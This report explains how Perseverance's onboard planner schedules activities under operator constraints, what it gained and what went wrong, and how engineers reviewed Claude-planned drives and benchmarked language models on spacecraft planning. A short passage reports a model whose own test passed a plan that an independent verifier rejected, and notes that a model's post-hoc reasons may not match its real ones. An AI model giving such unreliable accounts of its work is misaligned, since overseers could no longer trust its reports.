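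Operators also set limits for the plan as a whole. Gaines lists minimum and maximum battery charges, and the charge that must remain at "handover", when the next plan takes over. Operators have five main controls for individual activities.

| Control | What operators set | What the rover can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | The earliest start and latest end | When to start within the window |
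| Pin | A single start time | Whether the activity can run at that time |
| Dependency | What must have happened to another activity first | When each activity starts |
| Cutoff | When the activity must stop | How long it runs before then |
| Optional status | That the plan does not need the activity | Whether to run it |

Operators often combine these controls. Deliz and colleagues give the example of pictures that the rover takes after a drive. The pictures must follow a successful drive, end at least an hour before sunset for good light, and finish before the communication pass that supplies data for the next planning shift. Suppose sunset is at 18:30, the pass begins at 17:00 and the pictures take 30 minutes. The rover must then start them by 17:00 to have good light, and by 16:30 to finish before the pass. Operators approve the whole range of start times from the end of the drive to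 16:30.

Operators also have to decide what should happen to the rest of the plan if one activity fails or doesn't fit. Parjan and Gaines tested this with four activities, A to D, each depending on the one before. In one test, B ran so long that C no longer had time to run. The planner dropped D as well if D required C to have finished, but D still ran if it required C either to have finished or not to be in the timetable. Both conditions keep D from running before C, but the second allows later activities to run when an earlier one is dropped.

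Operators can also combine these conditions with the stricter one that an activity must succeed. In another test, activity C required activity A to succeed but activity B only to finish. When the engineers made A fail, the planner dropped C but still ran the two activities after it. The rover's drivers planned to structure their activities this way.

Some details of these conditions are easy to get wrong. For example, an operator might require that activity X has not run. If X is not in the current plan or either of the two before it, the planner treats the condition as false, even though X has not run. Connell and colleagues say that the planning editor, COCPIT, offers operators only some of the combinations that the flight software accepts, partly to limit how much operators have to keep in mind.

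Hazelrig and colleagues explain that the ground software leaves out optional activities when it predicts how much energy a plan will use. Operators can therefore approve more work than the prediction allows, as long as the required activities fit. The rover then adds an optional activity only if it has enough charge. This uses some of the margin in the ground prediction without making the prediction less cautious.

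Ground software also adds limits automatically, such as keeping incompatible activities out of communication passes. Operators can override some of these limits. For example, after the mission again allowed SuperCam's camera to work during orbiter passes, updating the automatic rule would take another month or two, so operators permitted the camera's use by hand until then.

### Do scientists still control the timing?

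Waldram reports that before the change, the team told scientists, "YOU still control when your activities are allowed to happen." The software would adjust the times, and scientists would still control the content.

The promise that the rover will do only what operators allowed is mostly accurate if "allowed" is read strictly. The planner cannot start an activity before its time window opens or after its last permitted start, and a team that needs an exact start time can still fix it. The planner also works only with activities in the approved file, whereas the software on EO-1 could request a new image of a volcano.

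But an activity that is allowed to run at a certain time may still not run. The rover may leave it out because a higher-priority activity has used the time or energy, and software normally sets the priorities. Individual scientists don't control the window directly either. COCPIT's "power users" adjust the time constraints, so the "you" in the promise means the operations team as a whole.

Scientists also have to state requirements that a fixed timetable used to meet automatically. Even if the approved forecast puts two pictures half an hour apart, the rover may take them three hours apart unless a constraint prevents it. Hazelrig and colleagues found that users generally knew what they wanted, but it was difficult to get them to say so early enough.

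The rover's freedom to move an activity within its time window can help or hurt an observation. Waldram describes a film of dust devils (small whirlwinds) that the rover recorded two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, which delighted the scientist. But the planner had no information about when dust devils were likely, so it could just as easily have moved the film to a worse time in the same window.

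A window also limits an activity's start time more firmly than its end time. An observation that is expected to take an hour and should end by 17:00 can start at 16:00. If it takes 70 minutes, it ends at 17:10 unless operators have set a cutoff.

The developers knowingly made one part of the promise approximate. Several observations with different windows may share a single block on the rover, so ground software has to combine their windows into one. At first, the software allowed the block to run only when every observation's window was open. Hazelrig and colleagues say the developers had feared that breaking a promise to a science team would destroy trust in the system. But the science teams found the strict rule "draconian" and accepted a looser one that should work 99 per cent of the time.

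Suppose a block contains two 20-minute pictures, taken one after the other. The first may run between 11:00 and 13:00, and the second between 12:00 and 14:00. Under the strict rule, the whole block must fit between 12:00 and 13:00, so it can start only between 12:00 and 12:20. A looser rule could account for the order of the pictures and let the block start as early as 11:40, because the second picture would not begin until 12:00, and as late as 12:40.

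This gives the planner an hour to choose from instead of 20 minutes. But if the block starts at 11:40 and the first picture takes only 15 minutes, the second begins at 11:55, five minutes before its own window opens. For most observations that would hardly matter. If it did matter, the team would need a separate block or a narrower window, and a narrower window makes the rover more likely to miss the observation altogether.

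### Simulating the likeliest sol

Before sending the file to Mars, operators run it through SSim, a simulator built from parts of the rover's flight software. SSim starts from the latest data on the rover's condition. It checks that the file is valid, generates a timetable, simulates the rover carrying it out, and makes new timetables when simulated events require them. Operators review the results in much the same form as data from the rover.

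The team's original idea, which Hazelrig and colleagues call simulating the "multiverse", was more ambitious. Operators would look for bad outcomes among many simulated sols and change the plan to prevent them before approving it. In 2022, Gaines and colleagues described a prototype that showed operators the range of results, in addition to their prototype for simulating many possible sols.

The number of possible sols grows very quickly with the number of activities. Ten activities that can each end early, on time or late give 59,049 combinations, before counting failures, temperatures or battery charge. Rather than simulate them all, the mission chose to simulate the most likely sol, approve the plan if the result was acceptable, and deal with other problems if they happened.

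Hazelrig and colleagues argue that the way people use the rover rules out most of the schedules it could theoretically produce. Most cameras work in daylight, instruments on the same mast or arm often cannot work at the same time, and operators do not plan blind drives at midnight. Time windows and dependencies narrow the possibilities further. The team also has no time to prepare two different sols and let the rover choose, so the rover will not drill a rock when operators planned a drive.

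They say this is generally enough to tell how the day will go, even if some activities happen in a different order. That seems reasonable for the broad outline of a sol, but they do not report how often the simulated and actual timetables matched. Connell and colleagues note that the simulation uses predicted battery charge and temperatures, and that differences in how long activities take can trigger rescheduling at different times than in the simulation. The rover can therefore drop an observation that the simulation completed, for example because a motor was colder than expected.

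For outcomes that nobody simulated, the mission relies on restrictions around the planner. Gaines describes several:

- The planner has no control over communication passes, and separate checks compare its timetable with them.
- Its requests to sleep or wake go through the same program as commands from Earth, which checks that the rover won't sleep through a pass.
- The flight software checks whether activities conflict before it lets them use the same equipment.
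- Fault monitors watch the power, battery charge and temperatures, as they did when people set every start time. The team added monitors for battery charge and for errors in the plan.

Most of these protections already guarded the rover against operators' mistakes. They make it easier to approve a timetable nobody has seen, because a bad one should not damage the rover. They protect the science less. On EO-1, similar safeguards kept the satellite safe while CASPER deleted 11 images, and a fault monitor on Perseverance would not flag a missing panorama.

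### Finding out what the rover did

Under the master sequence, the approved plan was also a good enough record of when activities ran. With the onboard planner, the actual timetable can differ greatly from the plan, so the next shift needs to know what happened before it can plan further activities.

The rover sends back snapshots of its timetable, including which activities have run and when the rest are currently scheduled to run. Operators can view both these snapshots and SSim's forecast in SP Dashboard.

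Another program, AutoRML, copies the approved COCPIT plan and replaces the forecast times with those in the latest data. This "as-run" plan gives operators a familiar view of the sol. It is also the starting point for the next simulation and for estimates of power use. If the data arrives before the sol is over, part of the plan is still a prediction.

The snapshots do not record every step in the planner's reasoning, because sending them all would use too much of the bandwidth to Earth. Reich and Chien describe a diagnostic tool that reruns the rover's scheduling code on the ground, starting from the conditions recorded in flight. Engineers can then see each step, including the predicted energy and the equipment that each activity had reserved. If the rover has sent back those starting conditions, they can reconstruct much of the kind of information that EO-1's engineers had to download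 in logs.

All this helps people explain the last sol and plan the next one. But operators cannot use it to reject a timetable, because the rover has usually carried out the timetable by the time they see it.

### Testing and rehearsing

The mission spent two years preparing for the change while it continued to operate the rover.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2021 | The main test campaign begins |
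| July and November 2022 | A nearly identical rover on Earth carries out plans under the planner's control |
| February to May 2023 | The team meets weekly with the people who operate the instruments |
| April to September 2023 | Operators practise with the ground tools |
| May to July 2023 | The planner controls Perseverance in three trials on Mars |
| July 2023 | Staff attend "Flight School" |
| 2 to 14 August 2023 | Operators rehearse the whole process with the rover on Earth |
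| 5 October 2023 | The planner takes over routine operations |

Reich and Chien report 35 verification activities, each a group of tests for related requirements, with 182 test cases in all. The tests revealed 59 problems. Some led to software changes, but others led only to workarounds, such as a new flight rule, that left operators responsible for keeping the planner out of situations it handled badly.

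EO-1's team had tested mainly with simulated days of operations. Perseverance's team concentrated on testing one function at a time, such as heating or dependencies, because a rover's activities and surroundings vary more than a satellite's. They also converted plans from the rover's first 500 or so sols and ran them with the planner in control. Because they had real plans, they could drop formal testing with large numbers of random variations. Reich and Chien say such testing would have been critical if the planner had been in use from landing.

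Each of the three trials on Mars gave the planner more control. In the first, it ran the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities that moved nothing. The team checked that the planner could start activities early or late, stop one that ran too long, and give up control on command. The second trial added communication passes, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the third, the planner controlled the rover for a whole sol of real science and engineering work.

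Because the team wrote the plans for these trials well in advance, the trials showed that the software worked on the rover, but not that operators could write and approve such plans in an ordinary shift. The August rehearsal was a better test of that. Staff gave up days off to plan two sols with the normal tools and time limits. The rover on Earth carried out the first plan, and operators used its data to prepare the second. Waldram reports that the team met all the rehearsal's objectives except one, on heating that continued from one plan into the next, which it met only partially.

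More than 150 staff took part in Flight School, which had seven sessions and over ten hours of material. The mission also created a temporary role, the On Board Planner Chair, for an expert who sat with the operators and helped them write constraints and check the file. The Chair also produced the "as-run" plan afterwards. The role lasted about six months, until other engineers could take over its duties.

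Waldram gives no test results on how well people could predict the planner's behaviour after this training. Connell and colleagues say that agreeing on the new process and earning trust in it was often harder than developing the software. Operators could practise writing constraints before the rover used them, because COCPIT also supported constraints under the master sequence.

### Two phases and a way back

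In the first phase, automatic constraints on the order and movement of activities kept the sol the rover would carry out close to the one operators approved. Adding the constraints took extra development work, but Connell and colleagues considered it worthwhile because they helped build trust and let the team postpone testing the more complicated functions.

The same constraints left some of the planner's capability unused. If an early activity finished ahead of time, the rover could start the next one or go to sleep, but it could not bring forward a different activity that suited the gap better. Once operators were used to the system, removing these constraints became the team's highest strategic priority.

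From the second phase on, the rover could reorder activities and add optional ones, so the order shown in the forecast could change unless someone had required it. Operators had to think about which orderings mattered, much as MAPGEN's operators had needed to know which ones came from scientists and which the planner had chosen.

The mission also wrote down when it would go back to the master sequence. Many of the criteria concerned the operators' working day:

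- On the first day, a ten-hour shift was acceptable if the problems looked like temporary growing pains.
- After that, a shift of 8 to 8.5 hours for one sol, or more than nine for several, counted as long. Several long single-sol shifts in a row would lead the team to reconsider.
- The team would decide by Thursday whether to use the planner for Friday's three-sol plan.
- Faults in SSim could justify going back if they left a gap in the checks on commands.
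- So could too many workarounds. To measure the burden, the team would multiply each workaround's complexity by its duration, then add up the results for each role and for the whole shift. They called the total for one role "role pain".

The only criterion about the rover itself concerned heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner. The team would probably go back "if thermal even so much as looks at us weirdly". The list has no threshold for lost observations, so people had to judge how many would be too many. This fits the team's expectation that operators would struggle before any problems with the rover appeared.

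Returning to the master sequence would have been possible but awkward. Waldram explains that if the planner could not support every kind of work the rover did, the mission would have to maintain two systems and train people to switch between them, which would increase the risk of command errors. The team therefore made sure that each kind of work had at least a usable solution before the planner took over. According to Chien, as of September 2025 the mission had returned to the master sequence only while the Sun was between Earth and Mars. Other accounts add exceptions for software updates and recovery from faults.

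### Features that stayed off

The flight software has several functions that Perseverance's mission decided not to use.

| Function | What it would let the planner do |
|---|---|
| Expanding activities | Continue an activity until time or energy ran out |
| Switch groups | Choose a more demanding version of an activity if resources allowed |
| Preferred times | Aim for a particular time within a window |
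| Data limits | Take account of how much data the plan would collect |
| Pausing for a pass | Interrupt an activity for a communication pass and continue afterwards |
| Complex dependencies | Combine conditions in more complicated ways than COCPIT offers |

Waldram says the reasons varied by function but, as with preferred times, none of these functions was useful enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Hazelrig and colleagues ranked the planner's functions by how much time and energy they would save and how much they would add to the science. Sleep and heating came first. The mission uses the top seven functions. Preferred times came eighth, switch groups eleventh and expanding activities twelfth.

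Leaving out switch groups also makes a plan easier to approve, although Waldram does not give this as a reason. Operators know exactly what the rover will do if an optional activity runs, whereas with a switch group they could approve a small panorama and a large one without knowing which the rover would take.

Drives are a partial exception. Operators can let a drive continue until a set time of day, and the drive's own commands can stop it sooner if the battery gets too low. This gives the mission some of the benefit of expanding activities without using that function. Operators approve the route and the limits without knowing exactly how far the rover will go.

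In a few cases, the team had to limit the planner's flexibility because the hardware could not tolerate it. SHERLOC, an instrument on the rover's arm used to look for minerals and organic compounds, has a narrow range of safe temperatures, so its heating can vary only a little. On the small arm that handles rock samples, switching the heater on or off creates a mechanical load that can upset force measurements and even damage the arm. Operators therefore keep the rover awake through several activities in a row, even when the planner would normally put it to sleep between them to save energy.

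## What has onboard scheduling gained on Perseverance, and what has gone wrong?

The onboard planner now runs nearly all of Perseverance's routine work. Chien reports that by 25 September 2025 it had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols. These plans included 11,864 activities that scientists and engineers had requested, and the planner had made or revised its timetable 10,688 times. In the abstract of a 2026 talk, Chien gives totals of more than 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 activities as of December 2025.

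These figures show how much the mission used the planner. Measuring what the mission gained from it requires estimating what the rover would have done under the master sequence. The most convincing estimates come from sols when something failed.

### Recovering from failures and delays

Some people had doubted that the planner could ever handle sample collection, which Hazelrig and colleagues recall hearing called "too complex and risky". The planner took over on sol 934, and Perseverance first tried to collect a rock sample with the planner in charge on sol 942. It tried again on sol 947, but both times a fault check on a position sensor stopped the work.

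The planner dropped the activities that depended on the sample and put the rover to sleep. This saved about 1,000 watt-hours each time, or nearly 40 per cent of the battery's charge. Under the master sequence, the rover would have kept its computer on and its motors warm for work it could no longer do.

Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) report in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* that the team used that energy to try a third time, in a weekend plan that began on sol 949. The rover collected its sample and also drove more than 300 metres. They estimate that under the master sequence, the rover would have needed a sol to recharge after the first failure, which would have delayed the second attempt until the weekend. After that attempt failed, the team would have needed three more weekday planning cycles to reach the same point.

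The planner also handles heating that takes longer than predicted better. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, part of the arm took almost 30 minutes longer to warm up than ground models had predicted. The master sequence would have commanded the arm to move anyway, and the movement would have failed. The same kind of failure happened eight times between sols 142 and 777. The planner waited until the arm was warm, and Verma and colleagues say this saved the arm activity and a later drive, and avoided two planning cycles of recovery work.

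It could wait only because operators had given that activity and the later ones wide enough time windows. With narrow windows, the same delay would have made the planner drop them.

### Driving further

Drives also benefit when earlier activities finish ahead of time. When the rover steers around obstacles by itself, it can keep driving until a cutoff time, so starting 20 minutes early gives it up to 20 more minutes of driving. Verma and colleagues estimate that earlier starts and slightly later cutoffs added tens of metres to a typical drive and 75 metres in the best case, for a total of nearly 800 metres in the first year. That is about 6 per cent of the 13 kilometres the rover had driven under the planner by the end of January 2025, four months after that year ended, according to Waldram.

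More than a dozen times, the planner started warming the motors for a drive in the first second that a new plan allowed. The rover's drivers began to take advantage of this. On sols 1002 and 1226, they ended a drive by turning the rover so that the next morning's sunlight would warm its motors, which could let the next drive start sooner.

The team made little use of the planner's greatest potential for driving in that first year. Operators attempted the kind of long drive they had originally imagined only once, in a weekend plan starting on sol 1003 that allowed for nearly 800 metres over two sols. A fault stopped the drive before the rover had begun to steer by itself.

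### Where the saved energy went

In its first year, the planner kept the computer off for longer and heated parts less, which saved about 10 per cent of the energy that the rover's generator produced. Much of the generator's output goes to essentials such as survival heating and communication passes. Verma and colleagues calculate that the saving was more than 20 per cent of the energy left for everything else.

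The mission failed to use about half of the energy it had saved. Once the battery is nearly full, the planner wakes the computer just to use up electricity. This used more than twice as much energy as all of the rover's driving that year.

The waste came mainly from the predictions operators used when they approved each plan. Operators have to keep the predicted battery charge above a minimum, and they often planned up to that limit. But the lowest charge the rover actually reached that year was more than 12 percentage points above the minimum, enough for almost two more hours of driving. The ground model treated each activity's changing power use as a steady average, and activities tended to finish earlier than predicted.

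The gap grew over weekends, when a single plan covered three sols. Of 45 such plans, 35 ended with the battery more than 90 per cent charged, and only one ended below 80 per cent. The rover then started the week with little room in its battery for any more energy it saved.

The planner uses the actual charge, but it can use spare energy only for activities in the approved file. People on Earth still decide how much to put in that file based on the cautious prediction. Moving the timetable onto the rover therefore removed only part of the inefficiency that the Curiosity studies found.

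The unused half still had some value. A battery that starts a plan with more charge also has a higher predicted minimum, so operators can approve more work even if the rover later wastes some energy. Waldram suggests three ways to waste less: make the power models agree, add more optional activities, and let the battery run lower so that it takes longer to fill.

### Optional activities and shorter shifts

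Optional activities are the most direct way to use the surplus, because the ground prediction leaves them out. In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, starting with sol 1319, the rover successfully carried out 96 per cent of them. They increased the number of activities by about 7.7 per cent.

That is probably the most the mission gained from optional activities, because operators might otherwise have required some of these observations and dropped something else. The count also gives a short picture of the sky the same weight as a drive, and Waldram says that atmospheric observations were a particularly good use of the feature. The 96 per cent partly reflects cautious predictions, since an activity that runs only when there is energy to spare should be left out fairly often if operators have estimated the energy well.

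Chien puts more value on the rover's ability to skip sols it would otherwise spend recharging, which lets it finish a series of dependent activities in fewer sols. He does not say how many sols it has skipped. According to Moffi and colleagues, mission planners forecast before launch that the system would shorten the rover's main mission by about 70 sols. Nobody can check this forecast, because the rover was already in its first extended mission when the system took over.

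Some observations may also have improved in quality. SHERLOC, the arm instrument with a narrow range of safe temperatures, works best within an even narrower one. Under the master sequence, cautious heating often left it warmer than ideal when an observation began. The planner can start heating later or begin the observation sooner. Gaines reports that this improved spectroscopy, but neither he nor Chien gives a measurement. The instrument's narrow limits also leave the planner little room to make such improvements.

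The system was also meant to shorten the operators' day. In 2018, the mission set a goal of planning a shift's commands in five hours, to be met from landing onwards.

| Mission and period | Time to plan |
|---|---|
| Curiosity, around 2020 | 7 hours |
| Perseverance's goal | 5 hours |
| Perseverance, average to January 2025 | 6.5 hours |
| Perseverance, single-sol plans, March 2025 | Under 6 hours |

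The last two figures, from Waldram and Hazelrig and colleagues, don't necessarily show an improvement between January and March, because the earlier one is not limited to single-sol plans. Hazelrig and colleagues do say that planning became an hour faster after the planner took over. Practice could account for some of that, as it did on Spirit and Opportunity. Moffi and colleagues had expected to reach five hours only with a third release of the planner, which would have let it pause activities for communication passes. The mission dropped that release after deciding the simpler system was efficient enough.

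### Anomaly reports

Perseverance's team files a formal report when something unexpected happens. It filed 159 between October 2023 and March 2025, and 25 of them concerned the new planning system. Waldram's count of 25 includes reports on anything in operations that differed from the old way of working. Waldram says the team caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover.

Moffi and colleagues had counted 19 reports by November 2024. The team therefore filed about one and a half reports a month both before and after that date. The numbers are small, but they don't show problems becoming rarer.

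Six of the 25 reports concerned activities that failed. Waldram divides these six by cause, apparently counting one failure that had two causes as a half under each.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Errors in the heating information prepared on the ground | 3.5 |
| Flaws in the onboard planner's software | 1.5 |
| A problem with a ground tool or procedure | 1 |

By late January 2025, the rover had carried out 7,810 requested activities under the planner, and reported failures were rare. In one case the planner failed to schedule an activity, partly because of its own software. In another, operators took the unusual step of starting a plan through an orbiter, and a software flaw made the rover reject the whole file.

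Heating caused the most failures. Before each plan, staff have to give the planner the warm-up times for parts. They had new scripts for this, but Waldram says the automation was imperfect and people still had to check the results by hand, which led to mistakes.

Operators also could not see everything the planner did with heat. Reich and Chien describe some of the complications. When the rover goes to sleep while a part is warming, control of the heater passes from the main computer to another unit. Certain parts can't be warmed at some times of day. If heating stops halfway, it's uncertain how far the warmth has spread. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, the engineers' workarounds for such limits reduced the planner's margins, sometimes below zero. A plan that seemed to have a few minutes to spare might therefore have had none.

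The team was also using three models of the rover's power, which still disagreed in March 2025. For example, if the battery had to stay above 40 per cent and the models predicted minimums of 44, 41 and 38 per cent for the same plan, the plan would pass under two models and fail under the third. Waldram says such inconsistencies contributed to the reports.

Waldram also lists errors in the rules on which activities may run in parallel. The mission's activity dictionary describes these rules in detail, but the rover's file has only a limited number of markers for equipment that activities can't share, so developers had to translate the rules into those markers. If the translation is too strict, the planner separates two activities that could have run together, and the second may no longer fit. If it is too loose, the planner may schedule both at once, and the rover's other software has to prevent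 the conflict. Waldram does not say which kind occurred.

Mistakes like these matter more than they did under the master sequence. Operators used to apply many of the rules while building the timetable, and could notice when one made no sense. The planner now applies whatever rules are in the file, after people have finished checking it.

Hazelrig and colleagues write that the new kinds of failure could make experienced operators less confident, because the causes were harder to spot and correct than a simple command error. They think people tolerated this only because the benefits were so large.

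### Constraints that were too tight or too loose

Other difficulties arose when the software worked as designed. It starts activities as early as allowed, which suits a drive that can use the extra time but can waste energy on a picture that would need less heating at noon. Hazelrig and colleagues worried that such choices would seem so strange to experienced operators that they would want the master sequence back.

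Operators can prevent this by narrowing the window, but the planner then has less room to fit the activity in. The original rule for shared blocks also produced narrow windows, and the science teams found it too strict.

Narrow start windows are especially risky for activities that need heating. Suppose an arm activity may start between 10:00 and 10:10, and operators expect the arm to take an hour to warm up. The planner starts heating at 9:00. If the arm takes 75 minutes, it isn't ready until 10:15, and the rover drops the activity even though nothing is broken and there is plenty of energy.

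Operators could avoid this by assuming that heating always takes much longer, but then the rover would waste energy on most sols. At first they adjusted the risky activities by hand, which was tedious and required them to understand details of the flight software. The developers decided that training the whole team to do this consistently would be a "nightmare", so they automated the adjustments instead.

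COCPIT therefore adds a helper activity that wakes the rover 20 minutes earlier. In the example, heating starts at about 8:40, so the arm is ready shortly before 10:00 even if heating takes 75 minutes. The mission put back some of the margin that the planner was designed to remove, but only for the activities most likely to need it.

### How far the evidence goes

Nearly all these results come from people at JPL who built the system or operate the rover with it. The paper by Verma and colleagues is a partial check, because it covers robotic operations as a whole and openly reports the wasted energy. But one of its authors, Stephen Kuhn, also helped lead the planner's development. Gaines and Moffi and colleagues give the same figure of nearly 800 extra metres, probably from the same calculation, so their agreement doesn't confirm it.

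Nobody has published a controlled comparison for Perseverance. EO-1's team ran two versions of its scheduler on the same four weeks of requests, whereas accounts of Perseverance mostly compare what happened with estimates of what would have happened otherwise. This works fairly well for a single drive or a failed sample, but over months it becomes guesswork because each sol's result changes what people plan next. Verma and colleagues say it is nearly impossible to project how the mission would otherwise have gone.

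The rover's record before and after the change doesn't settle the question either. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perseverance had driven 42.3 kilometres by December 2025, and Chien says it drove more than 20 of those under the planner. The rover therefore drove roughly 24 metres per sol before the change and 28 afterwards. By a similar calculation, it collected about one and a half rock cores per 100 sols in both periods, but that rate depends heavily on what the scientists find and how many empty tubes remain.

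Too much else changed for anyone to credit the planner with the extra four metres. In early 2024, the team stopped driving for two weeks to investigate a problem with the brakes. That spring, the rover spent two months in terrain too difficult for its automatic steering, and its drives averaged only 43 metres. In January 2025, wildfires near JPL stopped operations for 12 days, and in August the rover received new driving software. Between September 2024 and December 2025, the robotic operations team lost 25 people, more than half its members.

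On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, a record for one sol. Maimone and colleagues credit the operations team for making sure that the drive could start as soon as the motors were warm and continue as late as possible. They do not mention the planner as a cause, although it is designed to allow such early starts. Chien points out that the planner was in control when the rover collected a sample that may preserve signs of ancient life. However, scientists chose that rock, and the rover might well have sampled it under the master sequence too.

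No anomaly has sent the mission back to the master sequence, which Chien also takes as a sign of trust. This is some evidence that the problems were manageable, though the mission might also have avoided going back because the switch would have been disruptive. A count of the required activities that the planner left out, and of how many the team later recovered, would be a better measure of what the mission lost through the change, but the published accounts do not give one.

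## Can operators review a plan written by a learned model in the same way?

MAPGEN, CASPER and Perseverance's schedulers all follow rules that engineers wrote. A learned model gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, so operators have no written rules to consult. On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by a learned model. Operators could check these routes much as they check any other drive, but they had no comparable way to trace why the model chose them.

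The model was Claude, a vision-language model made by the AI company Anthropic. Such models can work from images as well as text.

### What Claude received and what it wrote

Rover drivers normally plan a drive by studying the terrain and marking waypoints, the places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. They usually space waypoints no more than 100 metres apart, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Between waypoints, the rover's AutoNav software steers it around obstacles. Claude chose the waypoints in the December demonstration.

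Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that JPL's engineers collected data and lessons from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude through Claude Code, a programming tool. Claude also had overhead images from HiRISE, a camera on a Mars orbiter, and, according to NASA, data on the slope of the ground. It identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples, joined ten-metre segments into a path, and then criticised and revised its draft. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, a format developed for Spirit and Opportunity.

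NASA and Anthropic give different accounts of what Claude could see. NASA says Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, but Anthropic says Claude had not seen the pictures from the rover's ground-level cameras.

### What engineers checked and changed

JPL ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. NASA says this tested whether the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation, which the mission uses every day, also predicted the rover's positions and checked for hazards. Neither account says whether the simulation found any problems.

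The engineers also reviewed the routes. Ground-level images, which Claude did not have, showed the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor more clearly than the overhead images did, so the drivers split the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic calls the changes minor, but reviewers who looked only at the overhead images might have missed the need for this one.

People prepared the data for Claude, planned part of at least one drive and adjusted the result before sending it to Mars. NASA's announcement slightly overstates the AI's role when it says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that rover drivers planned the start of the 10 December drive themselves, using pictures of the ground ahead. The map also shows "keep-in zones", which AutoNav was not allowed to leave.

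### Checking a route and explaining it

Claude supplied waypoints for the command sequence of a single activity, the drive, and did not plan the rover's whole sol. Neither account suggests that it decided when the rover would drive or which observations to leave out to save energy.

The route was explicit, so people could examine it and test it in simulators before the rover moved. They did not need to know how Claude had produced it, just as they can check a human driver's route without a full record of the driver's reasoning.

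Explaining why Claude chose a route is harder than checking that the route is safe. When a conventional planner rejects an activity, tools such as nogoods and Crosscheck derive the explanation from the constraints that caused the rejection. Claude's route came with no network of constraints. If it passes to the left of a rock, engineers can confirm that the left side is safe, but they can't tell from the waypoints whether Claude detected a steep slope on the right or both sides were equally good. They could ask Claude, but it would write its answer afterward, and a plausible reason might not be the one that determined the route.

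NASA's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* describes Caspian, a tool that shows drivers why the rover took one path over the alternatives. But it covers AutoNav's choices during the drive, not Claude's choices of waypoints beforehand.

The missing explanation probably mattered little in December, because an engineer who disliked a waypoint could move it and run the simulation again. It would matter more in an activity plan, where one change can affect the heating, the battery and everything scheduled later. Omissions would be a particular problem, because a simulator can check the activities in a plan, but a scientist can't tell from that check whether a missing panorama could have fitted.

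### What two drives can show

The drives show that a general-purpose model can write a route in the rover's own command format, that the route can pass the mission's usual checks after small changes, and that the rover can then drive it. On NASA's map of the second drive, the actual path closely follows the planned one.

Two drives are too few to show how often such routes would fail. A method that failed on one drive in five would still complete two drives without failure 64 per cent of the time. It is also difficult to judge the waypoints by how a drive turns out, because AutoNav can steer around a rock that the route's planner overlooked.

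No one published a comparison of Claude's routes with routes that human drivers planned over the same ground. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that the engineers expect the model to halve the time needed for route planning. It gives no figures with this estimate for the time spent preparing the data or reviewing the routes.

It is unclear whether the mission has used Claude for more drives. Loupia's *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (August 2026) says that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, but this may refer only to the December drives. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (October 2026) still describes the waypoints as "selected by rover planners on Earth".

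### A vision-language model in orbit

Another learned model has since run on a satellite, but it interpreted images rather than planning. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) reports the first demonstration of a vision-language model in orbit, on 16 April 2026. Fernholz (2026) appears to describe the same test in *A satellite just learned to find things on its own*. In that account, JPL's software ran on YAM-9, a satellite built by Loft Orbital, and identified its targets without analysts on the ground.

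A vision-language model that analyses satellite images is closer to EO-1's image analysis software than to CASPER, the satellite's planner. EO-1's software could recognise only the events its developers had prepared it for, whereas a vision-language model can search for something a user describes in words. A satellite using such a model would still need a planner to change its plan and fit in another image, as EO-1 did.

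### Plans written by language models

The studies in the rest of this section took place in laboratories or on Earth, and no spacecraft carried out the resulting plans.

*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether language models can write whole plans. It tested five systems on 35 planning problems of seven kinds, such as scheduling images for a group of satellites. Each system had two hours per problem to read the documents, write and run programs, and submit a plan. A separate program, the verifier, then recalculated what each satellite could see, where it had to point and whether the plan exceeded its resources. Valid plans received a score for how much useful work they did, and invalid ones received zero.

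| Language model | Valid plans, out of 35 | Score for scheduling radio contacts | Score for stereo images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 69.5 | 68.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35 | 66.1 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 60.2 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26 | 60.4 | 19.2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 23 | 37.5 | 0.0 |
| Best conventional method | – | 61.6 | 96.1 |

The best language model beat the conventional methods on four of the seven kinds of problem, including radio contacts. It did much worse on stereo images, which require two pictures of the same place from suitable angles. Kimi's plans for these were all valid, but the pictures often did not form usable pairs, so a check on safety and resources would have passed a plan almost worthless to the scientists.

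The models' checks on their own work were not always reliable either. In one run, the model misunderstood the task and wrote a test that found no issues with its plan, but the verifier rejected the plan. In more successful runs, models wrote a scheduling program and corrected it whenever its results differed from the verifier's. People could at least read and rerun such a program, which makes its choices easier to trace than those in a route the model writes directly.

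Each score in the table averages only five problems, and some of the stereo failures came from an ambiguity in the instructions. Newer models may also do better. Based on these results, Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that any real mission would need expert review, certified planning software, independent verification and human authority over decisions.

### Leaving the timetable to a conventional planner

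Other researchers use a learned model for only part of the planning and leave the rest to a conventional program. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Adaptive Heuristic Search for Agile Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rules of thumb for choosing which images to schedule. A conventional scheduler enforced the limits on energy and turning, and the model revised its rules based on the results. In six simulated scenarios with 50 to 200 imaging tasks, the plans were worth 4.3 to 9.6 per cent more than those of the best competing method. A poor rule could make a plan less useful, but the scheduler would still enforce the limits.

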